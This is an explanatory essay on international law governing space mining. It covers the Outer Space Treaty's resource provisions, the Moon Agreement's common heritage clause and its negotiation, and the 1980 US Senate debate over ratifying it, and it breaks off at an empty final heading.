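# Multilateral regimes for sharing space resources: the Moon Agreement, the Hague building blocks and the UN working group

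## What the 1967 Outer Space Treaty says about resources, and how space law is made

Space resources are natural, non-living materials in outer space that people could extract, such as water ice, metals and gases. Lawyers disagree about whether sunlight and orbits also count. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which every major spacefaring state has joined, bars states from making the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space their own. No rule with comparable support settles who may extract resources there, on what terms, or what they owe everyone else.

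States and experts have tried three times to write such rules. The UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement on 5 December 1979. The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group adopted its non-binding "building blocks" on 12 November 2019. A working group of the UN's committee on space is now drafting recommended principles and hopes for consensus by 2027, according to *Outer Space* (2026), the UN transcript of the April session where it reported.

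### Why the lunar poles matter

Water attracts the most interest. Astronauts can drink it, and an electric current splits it into oxygen, which they can breathe, and hydrogen, which burns with oxygen as rocket fuel. Lunar ice is valuable mostly because launching water from Earth is so expensive. The iron, aluminium and titanium in lunar soil are valuable for much the same reason, since builders could use them on the Moon. Some asteroids also hold platinum-group metals that might be worth the expense of bringing them to Earth.

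Older writing on lunar mining often focused on helium-3, a rare form of helium. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin found in 1985 that lunar soil holds a considerable amount of it, according to The Space Review's *Understanding the legal status of the Moon*. Helium-3 is a weaker reason to go to the Moon than water, because its main appeal is as fuel for a kind of fusion power plant that nobody has built.

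The Moon's axis is almost upright with respect to the Sun, so at the poles the Sun circles low along the horizon and never lights the floors of some deep craters. These floors stay cold enough to keep ice for billions of years. A few kilometres away, high points on a crater rim may have sunlight for solar power most of the year. Few sites offer ice and sunlight so close together, and two operators cannot put their panels on the same ridge. Good polar sites are therefore scarce, unlike lunar soil.

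### The articles that bear on mining

The Outer Space Treaty was negotiated quickly. Most of it repeats a declaration that the General Assembly had adopted in 1963, according to *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, an overview by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). In the summer of 1966, delegates held fifteen meetings on a Soviet draft and an American one, according to COPUOS's *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966). Dembling (1997), who was on the US delegation, recalls that the 28 negotiating states announced their agreement on 8 December and that the General Assembly endorsed the text unanimously eleven days later. The treaty entered into force in October 1967. It now has 118 parties, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Outer Space Treaty*.

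Article I gives every state the freedom to explore and use outer space, on a basis of equality, with "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". But exploration and use must be for the benefit of all countries and "shall be the province of all mankind". The meaning of that last phrase was unclear even at the time. In July 1966 the British delegate admitted some difficulty understanding it and asked what it meant legally. Töpfer (2026), in *For the Benefit of All Peoples*, a master's thesis on this sentence of the treaty, found no answer in the surviving records.

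Töpfer bases her own reading on grammar. The subject of the sentence in Article I is the exploration and use of space, so the activity belongs to all mankind, not the place. She also relies on the equally authentic French and Russian versions, though the Russian word, which means a possession or wealth, seems to fit her reading less well than the French word, which means a prerogative. The grammatical argument is stronger, and if it is right, Article I does not make humanity the joint owner of the Moon. Töpfer concludes that the sentence still binds states, but that they have never accepted that it obliges them to share profits.

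The question of whether "use" includes mining came up in nearly those terms in 1966, when a French delegate asked whether the word meant something like launching satellites or "use in the sense of exploitation, which would involve far more complex issues". A Soviet delegate replied that the treaty was to cover human activity on celestial bodies as a whole. Töpfer takes the exchange as support for a broad meaning. It is weak support, since one delegate's answer did not commit the others, and the drafters did not later add the word "exploitation" to the text.

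The non-appropriation rule in Article II prohibits "national appropriation" of any part of space, including the Moon, by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". A state therefore cannot gain title to a place by planting a flag or building a base there, however long its crew stays.

States still defend this rule when another state challenges it. When Colombia ratified the treaty in March 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, was part of Colombia. Ten states objected in 2025, including Russia, the United States, Japan, Mexico, Germany and France. Overheid.nl's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, reproduces their notes. Most called the declaration incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose,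 and Russia wrote that it had no legal effect. These objections are good evidence that Article II has force against a claim to a place, but they don't show how it applies to mining. A company that fills a tank with melted ice is claiming a substance, and governments disagree about whether that is appropriation.

Companies are not parties to the Outer Space Treaty, but Article VI makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of "non-governmental entities". It also requires private operators to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", which in practice means a national licence. These provisions contradict The Space Review's argument that the treaty takes no account of private ventures. The treaty contains no test for which state is the appropriate one, and this is not obvious for a company with its headquarters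 in one country, its engineers in another and its launch site in a third.

Article IX governs how operators treat each other. States must act with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties. A state that has reason to believe its own or its nationals' plans would cause "potentially harmful interference" with the activities of others must hold consultations before going ahead. A state that fears interference from someone else's plans may request consultations. The article does not define harmful interference, and it sets no deadline for consultations and no procedure if they fail. Lawyers are also still working out what due regard requires, which was the topic of the symposium at the UN legal session of May 2025, according to COPUOS's *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025).

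States can consult each other only if they know about each other's plans. Under Article XI, states that conduct activities in space agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists of the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of those activities, "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". The International Institute of Space Law's *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (2026), the most detailed recent study, counts slightly more than sixty submissions that cite the article in almost six decades. There is no set format, timetable or penalty, and states tend to put out a press release instead of making a submission. The institute also finds it unclear when a notice under Article XI is enough and when a state must move on to consultations under Article IX.

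Another weakness, where mining is concerned, is that the duty falls on states "conducting" activities. That word is hard to apply to a mission still being planned, which is when a warning would be most useful. Delegates have been working on a reporting template, and the institute recommends that it allow for early notice of proposed missions, though filing would remain voluntary.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty does not contain the words "resource", "mining" or "extraction". Lawyers on both sides of the mining debate infer their conclusions about the treaty from general words such as "use", "appropriation" and "due regard".

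### How states make space law

The forum for filling such gaps is the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, or COPUOS. The General Assembly set it up in 1959 with 24 members; by April 2026 it had 110, according to Bond University's *Report by the Chair to the Legal Subcommittee at its 65th Session* (2026). It has a subcommittee for science and technology and another for law. The Legal Subcommittee, where delegates negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, normally meets in Vienna for two weeks a year. Space resources are one of many items on its agenda, along with debris, small satellites and the unsettled question of where outer space begins. The subcommittee held 20 meetings in 2025, but the schedule in UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026) has only 12 for 2026, with a limit of three or four minutes on each statement.

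COPUOS works by consensus, which means that a text goes forward only if no member objects. The practice goes back to an informal understanding that the chairman, Franz Matsch of Austria, put on record on 19 March 1962. According to the United Nations transcript, he said members would aim to reach agreement "without need for voting". A text adopted this way has the assent of the rivals whose conduct matters most, which in 1966 were the United States and the Soviet Union. But any single member can block "even unenforceable recommendations", according to *The final session of the 61st meeting of the United Nations Committee*, a report by the Canadian space news site SpaceQ. Vague wording is often the easiest way to avoid an objection, and objections are more likely now that the committee has 110 members rather than 28.

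COPUOS cannot make law by itself. It sends recommendations to the General Assembly, and what happens next depends on the kind of instrument:

- A treaty binds the states that choose to become parties to it, and no others.
- A General Assembly resolution on space is a recommendation. It creates no legal duty of its own, though it can prepare the ground for one, as the 1963 declaration did for the treaty of 1967.
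- Soft law is the general name for agreed principles or guidelines that create no legal obligation. States may follow them anyway, or copy them into national licences, at which point they do bind companies.
- Customary law arises when states behave consistently in a certain way and do so because they believe that the law requires it. It can bind states that never signed anything. Many lawyers put the Outer Space Treaty in this class, as Töpfer notes, so a state outside the treaty would probably not be free to annex the Moon either.

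### A crater that two parties want

Suppose state A has licensed a company to mine ice on the floor of a crater near the Moon's south pole. State B wants to use the same crater, perhaps to drill cores of undisturbed ice for science or to supply a base of its own. Both states are parties to the Outer Space Treaty.

The treaty already settles much of this case. State A cannot acquire the crater by getting there first or by digging for thirty years, so it has no title to pass on to the company. It must supervise the company for as long as the mine runs, and it is internationally responsible for what the company does. The drills and tanks remain the company's property under Article VIII, since landing on a celestial body does not change who owns them. If one of the drills wrecks B's rover, B can claim compensation under Article VII from the state that launched the drill. B's people may enter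 the crater, and under Article XII they may also visit the company's installations if they give reasonable notice and B opens its own stations in return. If A has reason to think the mine would interfere harmfully with B's work, it must consult B before the digging starts.

The 1967 treaty does not make clear whether the company owns the ice it has extracted, or whether it may keep B's rover out of the pit during drilling. B can cite its right of free access to all areas, and A can cite B's duty of due regard for the mine, but there is no rule about which prevails. The treaty does not state that whoever arrives first has priority, though already being there is a practical advantage.

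If the deposit is small, the company could also take all of it. B would still have free access to the crater, but the resource would be gone. Whether B, or a country with no space programme, could ask for anything in return depends on how the phrase "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries" is interpreted, and state practice so far suggests that it does not support a claim to a fixed share. If A and B consult but cannot agree, the treaty provides no court or arbitrator to decide between them, and its consultation clause does not oblige A to hold the company back any longer.

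## The common heritage clause of the 1979 Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement is the only one of the five UN space treaties with specific provisions on mining. It repeats much of the Outer Space Treaty and adds that the Moon and its natural resources are the "common heritage of mankind". Delegates argued over that phrase for most of the 1970s. They agreed on it by leaving a later conference to define most of its content, and that conference has never met.

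### Places and materials the Agreement covers

Article 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) applies the rules about the Moon to every other celestial body in the solar system except Earth, so a company mining an asteroid would come under the same articles as one mining the Moon. States can replace these rules for a particular body by bringing specific norms for it into force, such as a treaty on Mars. The Agreement does not cover meteorites, because they reach Earth naturally.

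In the Agreement, the word "moon" also includes orbits around the Moon and flight paths to it, but this does not settle whether sunlight counts as a resource. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* examined a 1978 draft with the same wording on orbits and found that the draft barred ownership of a lunar orbit but had no rules for solar energy. The final text has no such rules either.

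Article 6(2) lets states collect and keep samples during scientific work, though they should consider giving some to other scientists. States may also use lunar materials "in quantities appropriate for the support of their missions". Under this clause, a research station could use ice for drinking water and oxygen, and probably to make fuel for the trip home. Selling fuel to passing spacecraft would be hard to justify, since the permission applies "in the course of scientific investigations".

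### What Article 11 requires

Article 11 opens with the common heritage declaration and then repeats the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on "national" appropriation. Its third paragraph goes further by barring any state, international organisation, company or person from owning the surface, the subsurface or natural resources "in place".

The words "in place" cover ice in the floor of a crater but not ice that a company has mined and put in a tank. The paragraph does not state who owns the mined ice. The later regime could also change the position, since the bans are "without prejudice" to that regime.

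In paragraph 5 the parties undertake to establish "an international regime, including appropriate procedures", to govern exploitation "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". They must meanwhile report any natural resources they discover, as far as is feasible and practicable. The regime's main purposes must include:

- orderly and safe development of the resources;
- rational management, which Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010), in *The Appropriateness of the Moon Agreement for Lunar Exploration and Use*, take to mean avoiding waste;
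- more opportunities to use the resources;
- equitable sharing of the benefits among all the parties, with special consideration for the needs of developing countries and for the efforts of countries that contributed, directly or indirectly, to exploring the Moon.

Equitable sharing does not mean equal sharing. Jakhu and colleagues read it as a balance between countries that invest and countries that cannot, and they note that developing countries' share need not be money. Data, training or access to equipment could count. The Agreement sets no percentage or formula, so a regime that gave a mining state most of the proceeds might still comply. The benefits are shared among "States Parties", so a poor country that has not joined has no claim under this clause.

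Paragraph 8 requires all activities involving the Moon's resources to be compatible with the four purposes and with Article 6(2). It has no starting date, which matters for what miners may do before a regime exists.

The Agreement does not define "feasible" either. A test plant that produced a few litres of water would show that extraction was technically possible, perhaps decades before anyone could do it at a profit. Jakhu and colleagues guessed in 2010 that negotiating the regime might take 10 to 20 years. If they are right, parties that wait until mining is nearly feasible will start too late.

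Article 18 sets out how a review conference can be called. Once the Agreement had been in force for ten years, the question of reviewing it had to go on the General Assembly's provisional agenda. The Agreement entered into force in July 1984, and the Assembly took up the question in resolution 49/34, which is listed among the documents on ESA's *Moon Agreement* page. For a conference to be held, one third of the parties must request it and a majority must agree. With the present 17 parties, that means six and nine respectively. The conference must also consider how to implement the promised regime in light of new technology.

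### What common heritage means

Article 11 gives the Moon and its resources the status of common heritage of mankind, but the phrase has little content by itself. Under paragraph 1, it "finds its expression" in the Agreement's provisions, particularly the promise of an international regime. Jakhu and colleagues conclude that lawyers should not import a definition from elsewhere. This mattered in practice in the 1970s because delegates to another UN conference were using the same phrase to design an international authority for deep seabed mining.

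In *Legal Support for the Private Sector*, O'Brien (2020) goes further and argues that common heritage is whatever the later implementing agreement makes it. This seems too strong, because the parties have already promised that equitable sharing will be among the regime's main purposes, so a regime with no sharing would break the Agreement. The drafting is still somewhat circular, since paragraph 1 defines common heritage by reference to the future regime, and Article 18 requires the conference to design that regime on the basis of common heritage. Apart from the four purposes, the negotiators would have little to guide them.

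"Common heritage" differs from "province of all mankind", which the Moon Agreement also contains. Article 4 uses "province" for the exploration and use of the Moon, as the Outer Space Treaty does for space in general, while Article 11 uses "common heritage" for the Moon itself and its resources. The treaty would be unlikely to apply the two phrases to different things if they meant the same. Christol (1998) adds that the province principle needs no formal management body, whereas common heritage calls for one. The first claim is right, but the second goes beyond the text, since a "regime, including appropriate procedures" could be an agency with its own staff or just a set of rules that national licensing offices apply.

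Common heritage also differs from the two traditional ways of treating things that have no owner. Lawyers call something *res nullius* if the first taker can acquire it, as states once acquired uninhabited islands. The non-appropriation rule already excludes this for the Moon. The high seas are an example of an open commons, or *res communis*. Nobody can own the water, but a fishing crew owns its catch and owes other countries nothing for it. Common heritage keeps the ban on owning the area and adds joint rules for extracting resources and some sharing of the gains. Christol aptly calls it a "modified res communis".

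The common heritage clause does not make countries joint owners of the Moon. Co-owners of a house can usually sell their shares, and they can ask a court to divide the property. No country has a share of the Moon, and Article 11 prevents even an international organisation from holding title to resources in place. The Argentine delegate Aldo Cocca came closer to joint ownership in 1967, when he told the Legal Subcommittee that mankind was a new subject of international law with outer space as its common property. The Agreement uses his vocabulary but does not make mankind an owner.

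### How delegates arrived at the text

Cocca's speech came a few months before Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed in November 1967 that the deep seabed should be the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly endorsed that idea in 1970. *Study of the drafting history of the Moon Agreement* (Marboe, 2019) reports that in June 1970 Argentina submitted a draft agreement applying it to the resources of the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Argentine draft would have given the benefits to "all peoples" and set different rules for resources used on site and resources brought to Earth. Egypt, India and the United States supported it.

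The Soviet Union answered in 1971 with a draft treaty that covered only the Moon and left out common heritage, but barred ownership of the surface and subsoil. According to Fukushima and Akiyama's *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition?* (2026), the Soviet delegation objected in a 1973 paper that "heritage" was not a term in Soviet civil law and could have only a philosophical meaning. The Soviet Union also refused to carry concepts over from the law of the sea. Belgium also doubted the phrase, and was still arguing in 1979 that common heritage was a moral and political concept with no precise legal meaning, according to the United Nations yearbook for that year.

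Jakhu and colleagues point out that the negotiating record shows the United States helping developing countries to keep the common heritage principle in the text, while the Soviet Union resisted it. This largely contradicts some later writers, who described the principle as a Soviet device for keeping private enterprise off the Moon.

By 1972 the Legal Subcommittee had approved a preamble and 21 articles, some with disputed passages in square brackets. According to COPUOS's *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1972), delegates still disagreed on three large questions: whether the treaty should cover other celestial bodies, whether states should announce missions before launch, and whether lunar resources were common heritage. The United States wanted the wider scope and proposed sixty days' notice of missions. The Soviet Union opposed both. The final text included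 the wider scope but not the advance notice; under Article 5, states need only give details of missions "as soon as possible after launching".

India and Iran included common heritage in their own drafts on natural resources. India also wanted to forbid exploitation except under the future regime. Developing countries argued that the Moon should have the same arrangements as the deep seabed, including an international authority acting for mankind.

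The United States accepted a future agreement on sharing but rejected a ban on using the resources in the meantime. Its 1972 proposal was more definite than the final Agreement about when the parties would meet. They would do so promptly once one third of them reported that practical use of the resources had begun or was likely to begin within two years. Until then, use was to "continue to be unimpeded". *The Negotiation of the "Moon Agreement"* (Tuerk, 2009) describes this proposal and the years of deadlock that followed. Tuerk, the Austrian delegate, wrote the 1978 draft that broke the deadlock.

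Austria's draft declared the Moon and its resources common heritage, but tied the principle to the Agreement and to a regime that states would set up later. Tuerk considers that link central to the compromise. The Soviet Union could accept it because recognizing common heritage would not also bring in the law of the sea. Developing countries got the phrase and a promise of sharing, and Tuerk recalls that they then stopped insisting on a moratorium.

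Brazil also deserves some credit, though its exact part is hard to establish. Marboe attributes the words "finds its expression" to a Brazilian amendment, and Jakhu and colleagues recall that a Brazilian proposal ended the Soviet opposition. But "finds its expression" already appears in the Austrian draft annexed to COPUOS's *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1978). In that draft, the Moon and its resources "shall be considered" common heritage "for the purposes of this Agreement". The following spring, some delegations proposed a shorter sentence in which the Moon and its resources "are" the common heritage of mankind. COPUOS's *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its Eighteenth Session* (1979) does not name those delegations. Brazil may have been one of them, or it may have supplied the earlier wording during the informal talks of 1978.

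In April 1979 all of Article 11 was still in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and some delegations wanted no provisions on resources at all. An informal working group reached consensus between 26 June and 3 July. All 47 members of COPUOS approved the text, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December.

Fukushima and Akiyama give three reasons why this happened even though the great powers disliked so much of the treaty. First, after the Apollo landings, the Outer Space Treaty looked too abstract, and poorer countries feared that a few states would monopolise the Moon. Second, COPUOS had roughly doubled in size since 1959, mostly by admitting developing countries. Third, any member could block a text, so members had to revise the wording until nobody objected.

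These reasons explain the pressure for a treaty better than the great powers' assent to it. Either superpower could have stopped the text, but the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom all co-sponsored the resolution commending it, according to the UN General Assembly's *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1979). The Soviet delegation praised the Agreement as balanced. The simplest explanation is that each superpower had won the point it cared about most on resources, and that letting a treaty through COPUOS did not oblige a government to ratify it.

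### Whether mining may begin before the regime exists

The Agreement does not expressly forbid or plainly allow mining before the regime is in place. Some lawyers find an implied moratorium, while others think states may license extraction in the meantime under certain conditions.

The case for a moratorium begins with the timing in paragraph 5. The parties promised to establish rules when exploitation is "about to become" feasible, so they seem to have expected the rules to come first. If one state starts early, the best deposits may be gone before the others can agree how to share them. The ban on owning resources in place covers everyone, and the regime is the only exception paragraph 3 mentions. On this reading, only the regime can grant a right to take the resources.

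Article 6(2) is probably the best textual argument on this side. It specifically permits states to take samples and to use materials in support of missions, and it limits the quantity. The drafters would have had little reason to include these terms if states could already take any amount for any purpose.

Supporters of interim extraction also rely on the words "in place". If the drafters had meant to stop anyone from owning extracted ice, they could have left those words out. Article 8 allows states to carry on their activities anywhere on or below the surface, subject to the rest of the Agreement, and Article 11(4) gives them a right of use. Article 11(8) sets a standard for "all the activities" involving natural resources. That standard would be most useful before the regime exists, because the regime would have its own rules. A defender of the moratorium can reply that Article 11(8) covers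 only prospecting and the uses that Article 6(2) permits, which is a possible but narrow reading of "all".

The drafting history supports allowing interim extraction more clearly than the text does. India explicitly asked for a ban, but the final Agreement does not contain one. Delegates could have followed the General Assembly's earlier declaration of a moratorium on deep seabed mining. In 1979 the United States told the Assembly's Special Political Committee that the Agreement placed no moratorium on exploitation. That statement alone would be weak evidence, because governments can describe treaties in ways that suit them. But it matches the recollection of Tuerk, who was trying to satisfy both sides, and Jakhu and colleagues also report a shared understanding that mining need not wait.

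In 1979, COPUOS also recorded its understanding that Article 7, which protects the lunar environment, was not meant to prohibit exploitation. This removes one possible obstacle to mining, but it has less bearing on the dispute because it leaves open whether Article 11 creates another.

The reading that permits interim extraction is stronger overall. Under it, miners must still act compatibly with the four purposes, and their governments must still help set up the regime. Either reading, however, gives some parties an incentive to delay. Under a moratorium, a party that opposed mining could prevent it indefinitely by refusing to agree on the rules. If interim extraction is lawful, a party whose companies are already mining has a good reason to prolong the talks.

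### The crater under each reading

Suppose both states in the crater example have joined the Moon Agreement, and B wants to take scientific cores from the crater as well as use it to supply a base.

If there is a moratorium, A has to withdraw the licence, at least for ice that the company means to sell. B can drill and keep its cores, and it can melt ice for its base as long as the base does research and the quantity fits the mission. The company might try to use the same clause as a contractor for A's own research station. The Agreement doesn't exclude this, and it could be difficult to tell a large research station from a small mine.

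If interim extraction is lawful, A can keep the licence in force. The company has a good argument that it owns the ice in its tank, but not the ice still in the ground, and it gets no exclusive right to the crater. Emptying the whole deposit would be hard to reconcile with rational management or with wider opportunities for others. A also owes some attention to equitable sharing, but nobody can calculate how much. If A offered the other parties survey data or a small quantity of water, B would have no agreed figure to prove the offer was too low.

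On either reading, B gets a somewhat better procedure than under the Outer Space Treaty. Under Article 15, A must enter consultations without delay if B requests them, and any other party may join. If the talks fail, B can seek help from the UN Secretary-General without A's consent. But the Secretary-General cannot impose a decision, and the Agreement does not create a court.

These results change if A stays out of the Agreement, because A could then license the mine without any duty under Article 11 to share the benefits or help set up a regime. Tuerk recalls that negotiators nevertheless saw the treaty as a regime valid for all states, which is why they required only five ratifications to bring it into force.

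## Why the spacefaring states rejected the Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement entered into force in July 1984, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever signed it, even though both had co-sponsored the 1979 UN resolution that commended it.

The American side is better documented, because Congress held hearings while the Carter administration was still undecided. The leading opponent was Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who had spent four years as the main American negotiator on deep seabed resources at the UN Law of the Sea Conference, which was drafting a treaty on the oceans. He now represented the L-5 Society, a group of about 3,500 people who wanted humans to live and work in space. Its name refers to a point that trails the Moon in its orbit, where a colony could stay in a fairly stable position.

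Ratiner argued that "common heritage of mankind" had already acquired a fixed meaning in the seabed talks, that a lunar regime would therefore copy the seabed regime, and that no company would invest for decades if it expected such a regime. The main replies came in July 1980 from Roberts Owen, legal adviser to the State Department, and Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel, who had led the American delegation to COPUOS the year before. Their testimony is in the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *The Moon Treaty* (1980). Neither man formally asked for ratification, because the administration had not yet taken a position.

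### Whether "common heritage" had a fixed meaning

Ratiner (1979), in *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, compared Article 11 with the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on the deep seabed and called their principles "virtually twins". Each text declares resources to be common heritage and leaves the details to a later treaty. More than 150 countries had since spent about ten years working out those details for the seabed, and Ratiner thought the result settled what "common heritage" meant. He added that several of the UN's official languages translate "heritage" as "patrimony", which in most of the world is a legal term for property.

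Some diplomats thought of the seabed as property. The Senate subcommittee asked Owen about a statement by Ambassador Pinto of Sri Lanka on seabed minerals: "If you take them away, you take away my property." A government with this view would be unlikely to let a company mine the Moon first and discuss sharing afterwards.

Owen replied that the Moon Agreement itself defines "common heritage of mankind", through the words "finds its expression", on which the Soviet Union had insisted. The American ambassador repeated this interpretation at the UN in November 1979, and nobody contradicted him. Owen also reminded the senators that the United States had been the first to propose the common heritage phrase once active negotiations began in 1972. Its delegates believed that the phrase had little legal content beyond a duty to try to negotiate a regime.

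Owen had the better legal argument. By 1980 Ratiner was relying less on law, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), an account written by his office. He told the senators that even if the legal definition of common heritage was open, most countries already had a practical one, and that companies would not risk their money on a lawyer's interpretation. He proposed that the United States refuse to sign until COPUOS agreed on a protocol defining the term in a way that protected American interests. Senator Adlai Stevenson, who chaired the hearings, asked whether the State Department could get a good definition. Ratiner said no, and added that the Senate would be glad to learn this before it approved the treaty.

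This was a clever test, because governments that really agreed with Owen should have been willing to put his interpretation in writing. But a refusal would have been hard to interpret, because delegates had needed seven years to agree on the text and many might have declined to reopen it whatever they thought of the definition.

Ronald Stowe, who chaired an American Bar Association committee on aerospace law but spoke for himself, suggested a simpler remedy, which was for the United States to attach its own interpretation of the phrase when it ratified. Owen said that such a statement would become part of the treaty relationship with every party that did not contest it within a reasonable time. But *Moon Treaty Update* (Henson, 1980) reports that a Senate staff member had told L-5 that the international court in The Hague would ignore unilateral reservations and look at how other agreements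 used the words. The staff member seems to have overstated this, because under the customary rules that Hosenball described, interpretation starts from a treaty's own terms, and a term has a special meaning if the parties intended one.

### Whether a lunar regime would copy the seabed regime

Ratiner had helped to negotiate the seabed rules, and he knew which general phrases had turned into which powers. He went through the draft seabed treaty point by point and matched its provisions to words in the Moon Agreement. His main pairings were these:

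| Words in the Moon Agreement | What Ratiner said such words had produced in the seabed talks |
|---|---|
| "common heritage of mankind" | An international authority that controls all exploration and mining |
| "international regime, including appropriate procedures" | A supreme assembly with one vote per state, and no guaranteed council seat for countries that have the technology |
| "orderly and safe development" and "rational management" | Limits on production, whatever the market wants |
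| "expansion of opportunities" | Quotas on how much any one country may mine |
| "equitable sharing" | International taxes and compulsory transfer of technology |

The draft seabed treaty also created the Enterprise, a mining company owned by the international authority. A private applicant would have to explore two sites of equal value and let the authority take one for the Enterprise. After 25 years, the assembly could stop private mining and leave the Enterprise as the only operator.

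These provisions made Ratiner's fear reasonable, but he could not reasonably claim to predict a lunar regime "with certainty", because "appropriate procedures" did not have to include an assembly.

Owen gave the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation some reasons to expect a different outcome. The lunar talks were 15 to 30 years away, and by then delegates would know how the seabed rules had worked. Countries with mines on land had pressed for conditions on seabed mining because they feared competition. But NASA's experts didn't expect lunar material to compete with those mines, since its main value was saving the cost of launching the same material from Earth. There were also other models, such as Intelsat and Inmarsat, the international organisations that ran communications satellites. Eilene Galloway, who had written a study of the treaty for the committee, thought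 a regime like Inmarsat entirely possible.

The point about competition is good for lunar ice and building materials but weaker for asteroids. If a company brought asteroid platinum to Earth, countries that mine platinum would have the same motive to limit production that nickel and cobalt producers had in the seabed talks.

Owen's fallback argument was that the United States could reject whatever regime was negotiated. It would have to negotiate in good faith, he said, but any regime would need separate Senate approval, and American companies could keep mining outside a regime their government had refused to join. Critics doubted that the United States could reject a regime so easily after joining the treaty and making it more respectable.

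The text is also less favorable to the United States than Owen suggested. The parties "undertake to establish" a regime, which seems to commit them to more than holding talks. Owen also claimed that the clause on equitable sharing left the United States with the "exclusive right" to decide how it shared its own benefits. This is hard to reconcile with Article 11, which makes sharing among all the parties a purpose of the international regime. If every country could set its own contribution, the regime would have little role in sharing benefits. American delegates had stated their views openly for years, but developing countries probably did not think they had agreed to this interpretation.

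Richard Darman of Harvard told the senators that a central question was how likely the lunar regime was to resemble the seabed one. Nobody could say in 1980, and the lunar conference has never met. Later changes to the seabed regime support both sides. In 1994, states dropped or softened several of the seabed provisions that Ratiner had attacked, so common heritage did not require them. But they did so after the United States and other industrial countries had stayed out, which suggests that refusing to join was an effective way to get better terms.

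### Whether uncertainty would stop investment

Ratiner said that a mining company developing a new resource studies samples, prospects for deposits, and then explores them and builds prototype equipment. This can take 15 or 20 years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars before the company sells anything. He argued that no public company would spend that much if governments might then make it politically impossible to start mining.

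The Agreement made this worse by calling for negotiations when exploitation is "about to become feasible", so a company that got its technology to work would trigger talks about whether it could use it. Ratiner called the result a "de facto moratorium". This was his most serious objection, and it applies whether or not mining is legal in the meantime.

Ratiner also claimed that the draft imposed a legal moratorium on mining, but his evidence was poor. An American delegate had said that the draft allowed experimental beginnings and pilot operations. Ratiner inferred that it must forbid full-scale mining, although the delegate had just said that it imposed no moratorium.

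Owen agreed that investors faced great uncertainty under the Moon Agreement, but pointed out that they also faced it under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which some governments and lawyers thought prohibited mining for profit altogether. The question was whether joining the Moon Agreement would increase that uncertainty. Owen thought parts of the agreement would help, because they implied that miners could own what they extracted, allowed them to place equipment on and below the surface, and barred other parties from interfering.

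Companies disagreed about the Moon Agreement. The US government had written to more than 25 of them, and about half of those that had replied by July 1980 expected the treaty to inhibit private mining. The other half would accept it if the United States attached the interpretations that the Bar Association's international law section had proposed.

Hosenball compared a lunar mine to a claim on American public land. The operator would report its location to the UN and could use the area it needed, and the rule against interference would give it "the equivalent of an exclusive privilege to mine". Harrison Schmitt, a senator and geologist who had walked on the Moon in 1972, objected that a mine needs decades of known reserves to repay its investors. Under this treaty, he said, a rival could set up beside it and take the ore the first company had been counting on. Hosenball answered that the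 operator would have a "de facto claim", but Schmitt wanted that made much clearer. Hosenball also told Schmitt that no one in the negotiating group had experience of mining.

Schmitt was right about the gap. In the crater example, the company could object if B's rover drove into its pit, but it would have a much weaker case for reserving the ice on the other side of the crater, because Article 9 limits a station to the area it requires. The United States could not solve this problem by rejecting the Agreement, since the Outer Space Treaty gives a mine even less protection.

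Robert Frosch, NASA's administrator, thought economics mattered more. He expected the technology might be ready to demonstrate between 2000 and 2010, after an investment at least as large as that in the Apollo programme. He described his attitude to the treaty as "massive indifference", and he disliked writing rules for activities that nobody had yet tried. Two technical witnesses, James Arnold and Edward Bock, also considered the economics highly speculative. Even so, according to L5 News, they felt the treaty's most damaging feature was probably that it discouraged private companies.

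The United States stayed out of the agreement, and more than four decades later there is no commercial mine on the Moon. The cost of travelling and working there was evidently enough to prevent one. Ratiner's argument could still matter once those costs fall, because a lender asked to finance the first mine would want to know what a future regime might take from it.

### What the United States would have gained

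Ratiner also made a simpler argument, which was probably more effective in Congress. At the Law of the Sea Conference, the United States was accepting seabed rules it disliked in exchange for freedom of navigation for its ships and submarines. It already had freedom of movement in space under the Outer Space Treaty, so he saw nothing it would get in return for accepting the Moon Agreement.

Supporters could point out that the agreement would require parties to report on their missions, shelter people in distress, consult each other and avoid interference. Witnesses before the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation acknowledged that the United States already did much of this. Hosenball thought the benefit was that the Soviet Union would have to do it too. Schmitt thought the exchange of information would still be lopsided, since the Americans already published most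 of what they learned.

These benefits were modest, and the administration's own witnesses did not claim otherwise. Owen wrote that the United States had seen no urgent need for the treaty in 1972 or in the next seven years. Stevenson asked why it was needed, since no country was known to have plans to mine the Moon. A White House science official replied that it was better to have a framework ready in advance.

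The best argument for joining was that it would give the United States influence over the regime. Stowe found it strange that people who feared a bad regime wanted the United States to leave the drafting to others. Jerry Grey of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics went further, warning that refusing to sign would make it harder for the country to conclude the cooperative agreements it needed in global markets. Both arguments assumed that many other states would join. Few did, so the United States lost very little by staying out.

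### How the Agreement stalled in Washington

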